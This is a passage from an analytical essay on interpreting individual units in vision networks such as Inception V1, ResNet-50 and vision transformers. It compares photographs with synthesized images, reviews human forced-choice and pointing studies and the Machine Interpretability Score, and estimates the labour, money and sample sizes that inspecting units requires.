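The formula gives 29 images for content that appears in 10% of all the images, and 299 for content that appears in 1%. Four images are enough only for content that appears in more than half of all the images. The formula also assumes that the person recognizes the content on seeing it, which isn't always true.

*Curve Detectors* shows what a thorough inspection of one channel involves. Channel 379 activates in 11% of cases across the dataset, usually weakly, so a purely random sample would contain hardly any strong responses. The researchers instead divided the range of activations into bins and drew the same number of images from each. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into four groups:

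- curves with the channel's preferred orientation
- imperfect curves, for example ones that were too flat or slightly rotated
- curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation
- images with no curve

The groups matched the activations well. Strong responses came from clear curves, weak ones from imperfect curves, and the most negative values from curves facing the wrong way. To judge how much each part of the range matters, the researchers weighted each activation by how often it occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the channel's average output.

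That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had not labeled as either kind of curve, though part of this is labeling error. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really there. The researchers then traced the activations back through the weights to see which features in the layer below had caused them, and found that many of the supposedly unrelated images contained subtle curves. They conclude that any second function of the channel would have to be rare, and 800 images can't support a much stronger conclusion.

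Labeling the module outputs of Inception V1 at 800 images per channel would require about 4.4 million labels, 80 times the textbook total. And curves are an easy case, because people agree on what a curve is and the researchers could draw artificial ones to test the channel further.

Choosing images selectively reduces the number needed. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated how well a description such as "lizard" predicts a unit's activation across all images. Random sampling is inefficient for this because most images contain no lizard. They therefore drew images more often when the activation was high and an image-text model gave a high probability of a lizard, then gave those images less weight in the result to compensate. This reached the same accuracy as random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. However, the method can only test a description that someone has already proposed,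 so it may miss a second meaning that nobody has thought of.

### Better synthesized images

Synthesizing several different images also shows more of what a unit responds to. Using a term that rewards differences between the images, *Feature Visualization* obtained four distinct curved patterns for channel 97 of mixed4a and several kinds of ball for channel 9 of mixed5a. However, rewarding differences can introduce unrelated details such as eyes, and the method doesn't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf balls.

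Using four images for each sign instead of one would raise the textbook budget from 10 to 16 images per channel, for a total of 87,808, but not every layer needs this many. According to the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, a person usually needs both diverse images and photographs to identify anything in mixed5b. Using the larger budget only for that layer would add 6,144 images, for a total of 61,024.

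Synthesized images are supposed to separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it, but this may not help people. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two regions of a photograph would change a unit's activation more if covered. Someone who knows that the unit responds to the dog in the photograph and not the ball should do well. People were right 60% of the time with no images to learn from, 68% with synthesized images, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as photographs. The differences between the kinds of image are within the margin of error.

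The network may also process synthesized images differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with the class outputs of Inception V1, because it is known what each one should detect. They synthesized an image for a class such as "crocodile" and compared the activations it produced in each earlier layer with those produced by photographs of crocodiles. In the first two thirds of the network, the synthesized crocodile was about as similar to real crocodiles as photographs of flowers or pizza were. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthesized image can therefore activate a unit very strongly through activations in earlier layers that differ greatly from those produced by photographs.

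This experiment concerns the final outputs, and the mismatch may be smaller for a channel in mixed3b, which has fewer layers below it. But Geirhos and colleagues also synthesized images for ResNet-50 channels that never activate on any training photograph, and these looked just as meaningful as the others, so a convincing synthesized image is not evidence that the network uses the unit. A few photographs shown with their activations would have exposed these channels, so photographs are worth inspecting even where the synthesized image seems clear.

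*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a compromise between the two kinds of image. The method starts from a photograph instead of random noise and changes it to raise the unit's activation, while penalizing changes in how an early layer of the network responds:

$$\text{img}^* = \arg\max_{\text{img}} \; \big[ f(\text{img}) - \lambda \, \lVert g(\text{img}) - g(\text{img}_0) \rVert \big]$$

Here *f* is the unit's activation, *g* is the list of activations in the early layer, $\text{img}_0$ is the original photograph, and λ sets how close the result must stay to the original. A person compares the original with the altered photograph to see which parts the method exaggerated. In the same kind of test Geirhos and colleagues used, the altered photographs produced activations much like those of natural photographs.

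The method can also insert things that were never in the photograph. For example, it turns parts of an iguana into a school bus when a school bus is the target. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds a mask that hides changes in regions that didn't contribute to the original activation. Each accentuated photograph adds one image to inspect, so accentuating the top four photographs of each channel would raise the textbook budget to 14 images per channel, or 76,832 in total.

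Accentuated images seem to help people only slightly so far. In a test on photographs that activate a unit strongly but don't resemble its top images, people chose correctly 58.4% of the time with accentuated images, 55.9% with ordinary top images and 50.3% with no images. These photographs were deliberately hard cases, the kind that a handful of top images explains worst.

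## How well people understand a unit, and whether larger models help

The number of images people inspect doesn't measure how much they learn from them. If units became easier to understand as networks grew, people would need fewer images for each one, which would partly offset the growth in the number of units. ConvNeXt-B has about 15 times as many channels as Inception V1, so the total work would stay the same only if each channel took a fifteenth of the effort.

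Researchers have mostly measured how well people can predict a unit's behavior after looking at a fixed number of images, rather than the effort needed to interpret it. If larger models had clearer units, accuracy on such a test should rise with model size.

### The forced-choice task

In a forced-choice task, a person sees two new photographs, called query images, from opposite ends of the unit's activation range. The person matches them to the reference images, usually nine from each end, and doesn't have to say what the unit detects. Borowski and colleagues, who developed this test for Inception V1, told participants without a technical background only that a computer program had "favorite images", and asked which of the two query images was another favorite.

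In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs and 82% of the time when they were synthesized. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right. Without reference images their accuracy was close to 50%, so they could not reliably choose from the query images alone.

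In a second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, accuracy with photographs was almost the same as in the first, but accuracy with synthesized images was ten points lower. The ten experts among the participants did no better than the others, so the drop probably comes from the choice of channels. The usefulness of synthesized images seems to vary more from channel to channel than that of photographs.

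Photographs might have an unfair advantage here because the query images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people want to know how a unit behaves on photographs. They also checked whether the channels that appear in publications are unusually clear. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels hand-picked for clarity than for random ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

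### Nine models compared

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the same test on nine models. Inception V1 was the smallest and ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million parameters, was the largest. The others included ResNet-50, wider and deeper convolutional networks, and a ViT-B. Two models were trained on 400 million captioned images with a method called CLIP, instead of on about a million ImageNet photographs. One ResNet-50 was trained to resist tiny changes to an image that would otherwise cause errors.

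The study covered 767 units, about 84 per model, and 30 people judged each unit. It collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 online workers. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks, which excluded people who missed obvious test questions or answered implausibly fast.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every model. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformers, than on Inception V1. Training a model on 400 times as many images didn't raise scores. Synthesized images helped less than photographs for every model that had them. The vision transformers had none, because there is no generally accepted way to synthesize images for them. Robust training made ResNet-50's synthesized images clearly more helpful, but still much less helpful than photographs.

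The study rules out a large improvement with scale, but not one of two or three percentage points. Zimmermann and colleagues considered a difference of 10 points practically relevant and chose the number of units to detect one of that size. In a pilot, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units, a model's average is uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, and the difference between two models by about 4.5. An improvement of two or three points would do little to offset a fifteenfold increase in units.

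On the study's project page, Zimmermann and colleagues call Inception V1 "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models", but most of the differences between models in the study are not statistically significant, so the models' exact order means little. The study also covered a limited range of model sizes. It couldn't include ViT-22B, which has about 250 times as many parameters as the largest model tested, because Google had not released the weights.

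### Less extreme test images

The 80% score applies only to images at the extremes of a unit's range. The strongly activating query image ranks around 180th to 200th out of 1.28 million photographs. To see whether people understood more than the extremes, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP-trained counterpart with query images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, but still took the reference images from the extremes.

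Accuracy with photographs fell sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower percentiles. With synthesized images, it was already close to chance at the 99th. Units that people found easy at the extremes were not necessarily easy at lower percentiles.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the step to the 99th percentile as a slight increase in difficulty, but it is a large drop in rank, from around 200th place to around 12,800th. The 95th percentile is at about 64,000th and the 85th at about 192,000th. Even an image at the 85th percentile activates the unit more than most photographs do, so a person who knew what the unit detects should still have some advantage.

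The harder test would be unfair if units responded to one kind of content at extreme activations and another at milder ones. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the activations of 15 Inception V1 units for signs of this and found a single smooth peak for each, without a separate bump at the highest activations. This is fairly weak evidence, because a channel like the one in ResNet-50 that responds to snow, and less strongly to dogs, could also produce one smooth curve if the two responses overlap. In that case the test would measure a real gap in what the top images convey, which matters just as much to someone relying on them.

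### Replacing the person with a similarity measure

Testing every unit of a large network this way would take far too many people, so in 2024 Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the Machine Interpretability Score, which estimates how well people would do on the forced-choice task for a given unit. They assumed that people solve the task by judging which reference images each query resembles.

The calculation starts with DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look to people. DreamSim passes both images through several vision networks that were adjusted to match human judgments. It then compares the resulting lists of numbers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and lower for less similar ones. Calculating the score then takes four steps.

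1. Compute the average similarity of each query image *q* to each set *E* of nine reference images:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{e \in E} f(q, e)$$

Here *f* is DreamSim. The strongly and weakly activating queries are $q^+$ and $q^-$, and the corresponding reference sets are $E^+$ and $E^-$.

2. For each query, subtract its similarity to the weakly activating set from its similarity to the strongly activating set:

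$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)$$

3. Turn the difference between these two results into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha \, (\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function σ gives 0.5 when the two differences are equal, and approaches 1 as the gap grows.

4. Average *p* over 20 tasks with different images for the same unit.

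The only number to tune is α, which Zimmermann and colleagues set to 0.16 using human results for 5% of the tested units. The formula can't be right as printed, because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so the gap is at most 4, and multiplying it by 0.16 could never give a probability above about 0.65. Yet the paper reports scores of 0.99. The calculation probably divides by 0.16 instead. For example, suppose the strongly activating query has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strongly activating set and 0.3 to the weakly activating set, while the weakly activating query has 0.3 and 0.5. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3, $\Delta_-$ is −0.2, and the gap is 0.5. Dividing by 0.16 gives a probability of about 0.96, while multiplying gives 0.52.

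Across the human results from 2023, the score has a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. Each unit's human accuracy is based on about 30 responses, so random error limits even a very good predictor to about 0.82. For averages over whole models, the correlation is 0.98. This is weaker evidence for the score, because two older similarity measures do equally well on model averages but reach only about 0.5 and 0.7 on individual units.

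Zimmermann and colleagues also tested the score on units that nobody had judged yet. In both Inception V1 and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, then gave them to 236 new participants. The highest-scoring units averaged 0.99 in both models, and the lowest-scoring averaged 0.63 in Inception V1 and 0.59 in ResNet-50. People did best on high-scoring units, worse on random units from the earlier study, and worst on low-scoring units. The correlation on the new units was 0.85, although choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

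### Results for 835 models

Because they didn't need to recruit people, Zimmermann and colleagues could score every unit in their survey of 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and Inception V1 had the highest. It also scored higher than the other eight models from the 2023 study when the query images came from the 2nd and 98th percentiles instead of the extremes.

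More accurate models tended to have less readable units. The correlation between a model's ImageNet accuracy and its average readability score is about −0.5 (values in the paper's text and figure range from −0.50 to −0.59). However, a model can be much more accurate and only slightly less readable. Inception V1 scores 0.908, and its first guess is right on 69.2% of images. A version of ResNet-50 scores 0.901 and is right on 81.2%. The drop in readability is somewhat larger for the most accurate models, and one with 88.1% accuracy scores 0.864.

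Most of the variation between models comes from their least readable units, whose scores differ a great deal. The most readable units score around 0.95 in almost every model. In the models with the most variable scores, a separate group of units scores only slightly above 0.5, so the images barely help a person understand them. Someone working through such a model would find many units as clear as those in Inception V1, but would also spend time on units that hardly anyone could interpret.

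#### Width and depth

Units in wider layers were more readable. The superposition hypothesis predicts this. If layers store more features than they have channels, some features must share channels, and wider layers require less sharing. For convolutional and linear layers, the reported correlation between width and score is 0.94, but that was calculated from the averages of five groups of layers. Across individual layers it is only 0.26. Width was also measured relative to other layers in the same network, and later layers are often wider, so part of the effect may come from depth. The finding therefore doesn't show that widening a whole network would make it easier to read.

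Depth had a less regular effect. Scores started high, dropped over the first fifth of the network, then rose steadily until they dropped again in the last tenth. In the human results from 2023, readability was clearly related to depth only in the two CLIP-trained models, where later layers were more readable.

#### Readability during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over the training data. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass and then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features such as colors and shapes, which people recognize easily, and later replaces them with more complex ones.

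The score was above chance even before training, when the weights were random. Many of the untrained units seemed to respond to color, so their top images looked alike. A unit can therefore score well without having learned anything. The score measures whether a person can match images, so a high score doesn't imply that the unit does something useful in the network.

#### An early test of sparse autoencoders

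The score also works for directions, which are weighted combinations of channels. Zimmermann and colleagues used it to test sparse autoencoders, networks trained to represent a layer's activations using a few directions from a large dictionary. For one layer inside mixed4b of Inception V1, the channels already averaged 0.912, and the directions did about equally well. For a less readable layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922. But the dictionary had ten times as many units as the layer, so at a fixed number of images per unit, a person would have ten times as many images to inspect.

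### Choosing correctly by elimination

All of these results rest on the assumption that people who choose correctly have understood what activates the unit, but there were early signs that this isn't always true. Three of Borowski and colleagues' participants said that the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions. The researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer, and couldn't tell how. In the 2021 test with covered image regions, participants reached 60% without any reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues considered several shortcuts that could explain this, such as assuming that a unit responds to the main object in the picture.

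Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested one shortcut. If the weakly activating images and one of the query images all show corn, a person can rule out that query and pick the other without knowing what the unit detects. To measure how much this helps, they kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal little or nothing about the unit. If people relied on understanding what activates the unit, they should have scored about 50%.

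They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50, over 2,480 trials, and 53.6% on a ViT-B, over 1,840 trials. Both results are reliably above chance, and the margins of error, about 2 points each, are too small to explain the difference, so the shortcut helps more with ResNet-50. This matters for the 2023 study's comparison of the two models, which put ResNet-50 slightly ahead.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
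| Accuracy in the 2023 study | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with uninformative images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the second row from the first and conclude that the ranking reverses. (They give the ViT-B's advantage over its baseline as 27 points, presumably from unrounded figures.) But subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, because a model with a baseline of 60% can gain at most 40 points, while one with a baseline of 53.6% can gain 46.4. Dividing each model's advantage over its baseline by its possible gain, as in the table's last row, makes the two models practically equal. The control experiment gives good reason to distrust the original ranking, but the reversed ranking is no more reliable.

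The shortcut may also be only partly a flaw. Images at the bottom of the ranking can contain content that suppresses a unit, and someone who recognizes this content has learned something about the unit. But they still can't say what the unit detects, which is what most people mean by understanding it.

The Machine Interpretability Score has the same weakness, because it imitates the same task. Rearranging the gap from step 3 makes this visible:

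$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^-, E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-, E^-) - s(q^+, E^-)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how much the strongly activating images help, and the second does the same for the weakly activating ones. Replacing the strongly activating images with uninformative ones brings the first bracket close to zero, but the score still exceeds 0.5 whenever the weakly activating query resembles the weakly activating set, as in the corn example.

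### Asking people to point and describe

Colin and colleagues developed two tests in which there is no wrong image to eliminate. In both, a participant sees a synthesized image for a unit, nine top-activating photographs, and heatmaps showing where the unit responds in each photograph. The units are sparse autoencoder directions from the last layer of each model. For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, the researchers selected the three directions that contributed most to the model's prediction.

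The localizability test asks the participant to click on the place in a new photograph where the unit should respond. A heatmap of that photograph provides the answer. Let *p* be the fraction of the heatmap's pixels that have a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the fraction that lie below the heatmap's average. The score is then

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

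A click on a spot of average activation scores 0.5, and a click on the strongest spot scores close to 1. Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level, but random clicks would score $0.75 - p_\mu/2$ on average, where $p_\mu$ is the fraction of pixels with below-average activation. This equals 0.5 only when that fraction is one half. For a unit that responds in one small spot, the fraction is perhaps 80%, and random clicks would average 0.35. Scores for such units therefore somewhat understate how well people understand them.

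In the semanticity test, participants write a short description of the unit. An image-text model then scores the description's plausibility by measuring how well it fits small crops from the top photographs. Unrelated descriptions score about 0.19, and participants' descriptions range from 0.13 to 0.35. A second measure, agreement, compares the descriptions that different people wrote for the same unit. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

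The study compared six vision transformers, using 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labeled images. The other four are foundation models, which people adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. The models are all about the same size except ViT-S, which is smaller.

| Model | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
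|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. People felt most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on localizability and agreement. How confident people are that they understand a unit is therefore a poor way to compare models.

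The size of ViT-B's lead depends on how the heatmaps are made. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. People may also be able to do well on the clicking test without understanding a unit, since always clicking on the main object will often be right if the model's units mostly respond to main objects. This could favor models that learned from category labels, so the test needs its own control with uninformative images.

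Of the properties Colin and colleagues tested, the best predictor of readability was locality, meaning how narrowly a unit's response is concentrated in the image. Across the six models, its correlation with the three measures was between 0.82 and 0.99. Models also did better if they grouped objects into broad categories the way people do. The correlations for locality may overstate its importance, because a small crop around the strongest response shows more of what a narrowly focused unit responds to, which could itself raise the unit's plausibility score. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues found hardly any relationship between a unit's readability and how concentrated its response was, though they compared individual units within each model and used the forced-choice task.

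### Which conclusions hold up

People still did better with photographs than with synthesized images when Borowski and colleagues showed them a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so the advantage of photographs doesn't depend on the process of elimination.

People who have studied the 18 reference images are still poor at predicting how a unit responds to more ordinary photographs, which is a problem for anyone who relies on top images. The cause of the sharp drop on these less extreme images is less certain than it first seemed. A weakly activating query from further up the ranking looks less like the weakly activating references, so it is also harder to answer by elimination, and part of the drop may reflect the loss of this shortcut.

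Inception V1's first place among 835 models is much less secure. The models' averages all lie within about 11 points of each other, and the baselines of ResNet-50 and the ViT-B differ by more than 6. Differences in how much elimination helps could therefore explain much of the ranking. The control experiment didn't include Inception V1, so it is unclear from these results whether it would keep its position.

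The newer tests provide some support for the link between higher accuracy and lower readability, although Colin and colleagues conclude that the two are unrelated. Across their six models, all three readability measures correlate negatively with performance on classification and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object), with correlations from −0.48 to −0.77. With only six models, even −0.77 isn't statistically significant, but these values are compatible with the correlation of about −0.5 in the larger survey. On a third task, grouping the parts of an object, the correlations are close to zero.

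None of the studies found that larger models noticeably reduce the work. The closest case is ViT-B compared with ViT-S, which has the same design and differs mainly in width. ViT-B scored 5.7 points higher on localizability and slightly higher on agreement, while plausibility was the same. But ViT-B is twice as wide and its dictionary has 7,680 directions instead of 3,840, so a person would have twice as many units to inspect, each only slightly easier to understand.

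## What inspection costs, and what a sample can replace

A small group has already tried to look at every channel in Inception V1. Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team until the end of 2020, set out to spend at least a little time thinking about each one. The group published a catalog of the first 1,056 channels, from the first layer to mixed3b, sorted into families of similar detectors. To decide what a channel detects, they looked at its synthesized image, its top photographs, and its connections to the layers before and after it. They reported that some channels received separate articles, while many others received only a few minutes of attention.

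In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 of about 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the 1,056 channels in the catalog, about 845 of the 3,000 came from there and about 2,155 from the rest of the network. That is 24% of the later units if the network has 10,000 in total, or 45% if the total includes only the early layers and the module outputs. Part of the drop from 80% reflects where the group started, but some units were also hard to describe at all. This began as early as mixed3b, where many channels are too complex to describe as a simple shape but not specific enough to name as an object.

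*Zoom In* mentions "thousands of hours" twice, once as the time it might take to trace every neuron and its connections, and once as the time Olah and colleagues had already spent studying individual neurons. If they had spent about 3,000 hours, that would be roughly one hour for each unit they understood well. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but there is no better figure for how long it takes to understand a unit rather than glance at it.

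After understanding the units, the second step in Olah's plan was to understand the weights that connect them. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. Inception V1, a small network, has 6.8 million parameters.

### From minutes to working years

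At one minute per channel, a person has six seconds for each of the textbook's ten images. The table compares this pace with the rough figure of one hour per unit, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| What a person inspects | Units | One minute each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module outputs of Inception V1 | 5,488 | 91 hours | 2.7 years |
| All convolutional channels of Inception V1 | 7,280 | 121 hours | 3.6 years |
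| ResNet-50 | 26,560 | 443 hours | 13 years |
| ViT-22B | 1,179,648 | 9.8 years | 590 years |
| The 835 models in the 2024 survey | 70 million | 583 years | 35,000 years |

One person could look at all of Inception V1's pictures in ninety-one hours, a little over two weeks of full-time work. Even ViT-22B would take ten people about a year, which is not a large amount of labor for an important model. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people might be willing to use large amounts of human labor to audit a network if the stakes were high enough.

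Six seconds per image is a realistic pace for simple judgments. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) paid participants $2.79 for a task of about 55 trials, aiming for a wage of $15 an hour. This implies they expected the task to take about 11 minutes, or 12 seconds per trial, and each trial showed 20 images. But participants only had to choose between two photographs. They didn't have to say what the unit detects, or notice that it responds to something else at lower activations. One minute per unit is enough to write a label such as "wheel", but a reliable description probably takes closer to an hour.

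### What the published prices pay for

Two published estimates give the cost of testing whole networks on people. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running the forced-choice task on the roughly 7,000 units of Inception V1 would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues wrote that testing all 70 million units in their survey would cost more than $1 billion.

The first of these estimates comes to about $3.60 per unit, or $250 million for 70 million units. The second seems to be based on the total cost of the 2023 study, about $12,000 for 767 units. That is $15.60 per unit, or $1.1 billion for 70 million.

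The prices differ because they cover different amounts of work. The estimate for Inception V1 assumes 30 responses per unit, enough for one version of the test. The 2023 study collected 133,310 responses, about 174 per unit. Most units appeared in more than one version, and the researchers also paid for the 57,310 responses that failed the quality checks.

The study paid about 9 cents per response, which works out to about 16 cents per usable response. At that rate, running one version of the test with thirty usable responses per unit would cost about $4.70 per unit, or $33,000 for 7,000 units and $330 million for 70 million. The researchers discarded 10,570 responses only because a technical fault had let some workers take part more than once, so a repeat might be slightly cheaper.

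Computing adds little to the cost if the reference images are photographs. Finding the photographs for all nine models together took at most 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Synthesized images cost much more because the study searched for good settings separately for each unit. For 100 units of a typical model, 25 graphics processors ran for about 12 hours, or three processor-hours per unit. At that rate, the module outputs of Inception V1 would take about 16,500 processor-hours and cost about €2,000 at the study's electricity price, which is still only about a tenth of what the participants would cost.

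Colin and colleagues paid far less per unit in 2026. They recruited about 440 people at $2.95 each to test 5,895 sparse autoencoder directions, or about 22 cents per direction before any platform fees. Each response cost about 9 cents, the same as in 2023, so the saving came from collecting about 2.5 responses per direction instead of 174.

Checking whether a written description of a unit is right costs more. Oikarinen and colleagues paid raters 6 cents to mark which of 15 images fit a description. At that rate, having three people rate each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 for a single description. They reduced this to 72 cents by choosing 90 informative images and using two raters. They also paid to run MAIA, an AI agent that does its own experiments on a unit and then writes a description, at about $65 for 100 channels of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 units of a ViT-B.

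| What the money pays for | Price per unit | 5,488 module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a description against every validation image | $600 | $3.3 million |
| Forced-choice task, all versions and rejected responses | $15.60 | $86,000 |
| Forced-choice task, 30 responses at the estimated price | $3.60 | $20,000 |
| Description by an AI agent | $0.65 to $1.16 | $3,600 to $6,400 |
| Checking a description on 90 chosen images | $0.72 | $4,000 |
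| Two or three responses to the pointing and describing tests | $0.22 | $1,200 |

Only the AI agent's price includes a description of every unit. In Colin and colleagues' study, people wrote descriptions for about 300 directions per model and only clicked on images for the rest. The forced-choice task produces only a score, so after spending $20,000 on Inception V1, a researcher would know which channels are readable but not what they detect.

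#### Why rating every image can give a worse answer

The $600 check would also be unreliable, because Oikarinen and colleagues found that their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose that the description "lizard" fits 50 of the 50,000 images, about the size of one ImageNet category. If errors are random, a single rater would correctly mark about 44 images and wrongly mark about 6,500. Taking the majority of three raters would still leave about 2,300 wrong marks, so nearly all the images marked "lizard" would contain no lizard.

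Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the raters' answers with a prior probability, meaning an estimate made before anyone has looked. If two raters both say yes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the image really fits the description:

$$P = \frac{0.87^2 \, \pi}{0.87^2 \, \pi + 0.13^2 \, (1 - \pi)}$$

π is the prior probability. If π is 1%, two yes answers raise it only to 31%, but if an image-text model has already put it at 50%, they raise it to 98%. With this correction, the researchers expected the 72-cent check to be off by about 12% on average, or 16% if every image started from the same prior. They spent $720 checking 1,000 descriptions, and estimate that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 with randomly chosen images and simpler ways of combining the answers.

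A well-chosen sample can replace most of the images for one unit, at least for testing an existing description. Whether a sample of units can represent a whole network depends on the purpose of the inspection.

### Estimating a model's average from a few units

A small sample of units is enough to estimate how readable a model's units are on average. In a pilot for their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues collected judgments on 80 neurons of DINOv2, which had an average score of 0.5555. They then simulated smaller studies by drawing smaller sets of these judgments, 200 times for each design, and measured how much the average varied.

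| Design | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.5586 | 0.0291 |
| 30 units | 0.5541 | 0.0142 |
| 60 units | 0.5552 | 0.0057 |
| One image per unit, one trial | 0.5475 | 0.0376 |
| One image per unit, three trials | 0.5484 | 0.0278 |
| Ten images per unit, one trial each | 0.5509 | 0.0083 |

The results for 30 and 60 units look better than they would in a real study, because the smaller sets come from the same 80 units that define the correct answer. A set of 60 already contains three quarters of them. If *n* units come from a group of *N*, and scores vary between units with a standard deviation of *s*, the average varies by

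$$\text{SD} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{\frac{N - n}{N - 1}}$$

With *N* = 80 and *s* = 0.098, this formula matches the pilot's figures for 10 and 30 units and comes close for 60. In a model with thousands of units, the second square root is nearly 1, so the standard deviation is about 0.018 for 30 units and 0.013 for 60. The figure for 60 is more than twice the pilot's but still small. A sample of 60 units gives the average to within about 0.025 in either direction, with 95% confidence.

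Complete inspection takes much more work in a model with more units, but the sample needed to estimate an average score, or how common a type of unit is, hardly grows. If scores vary equally from unit to unit in both models, 60 random units estimate the average score of ViT-22B's 1.2 million units about as well as that of Inception V1's 5,488. About 360 random channels would be enough to estimate, to within 5 percentage points, what share of Inception V1's module outputs are polysemantic, provided that people can recognize a polysemantic channel. Olah's catalog of 1,056 channels is much larger but can't be used for this estimate, because it covers only the earliest layers.

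Comparing two models takes more units, especially if the models differ only slightly. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they needed 86 units per model to detect a difference of 10 percentage points reliably, but they used 84 so that the units divided evenly among the participants. Halving the difference quadruples the number of units needed, so detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 344 units per model. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 2,150, which would cost about $10,000 per model at $4.70 per unit.

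#### More units or more judgments

Colin and colleagues concluded from their pilot that testing many units is better than testing each one thoroughly. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. The designs with fewer trials seem to keep all 80 units, while the designs with fewer units keep every judgment on each unit, so the two kinds don't require the same amount of testing. The design that did worst also tested many units, with one trial for each of the 80.

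The conclusion is right, though, for a simpler reason. If people judge each of *n* units *m* times, the variance of the model's average is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{e^2}{nm}$$

where *e* is the standard deviation of single judgments around a unit's true score. A budget fixes the total number of judgments, *nm*, and with it the second term. The first term depends only on the number of units, so the best plan is to judge as many units as possible once each.

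Suppose people are right 80% of the time on average and *s* is 0.15. With 2,520 responses, testing 84 units 30 times each estimates the average to within about 3.5 percentage points, while testing 2,520 units once each estimates it to within about 1.6 points.

But the second plan provides almost no information about any particular unit, since each gets only one response, which is either right or wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues chose 30 responses per unit because they also wanted usable scores for individual units. Adding units can also require more computation. At three processor-hours per unit, synthesizing images for 2,520 units would take 7,560 processor-hours, compared with 252 for 84 units.

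### Finding a rare unit

An average can hide a single very important unit. In his talk, Olah describes a unit in Inception V1 that detects animal heads and necks facing right. When the researchers removed it, the network misclassified animals facing right. A random sample of 60 channels would estimate the network's average readability well, but would have only about a 1% chance of including that unit.

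To see how large a sample would have to be, suppose that *r* of a network's *N* units are special in some way, and a person inspects *n* units at random. The first special unit is outside the sample with probability (*N* − *n*)/*N*. If it is, the second is outside with probability (*N* − *n* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The chance of missing all of them is

$$P(\text{miss all}) = \prod_{i=0}^{r-1} \frac{N - n - i}{N - i} \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^r$$

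For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

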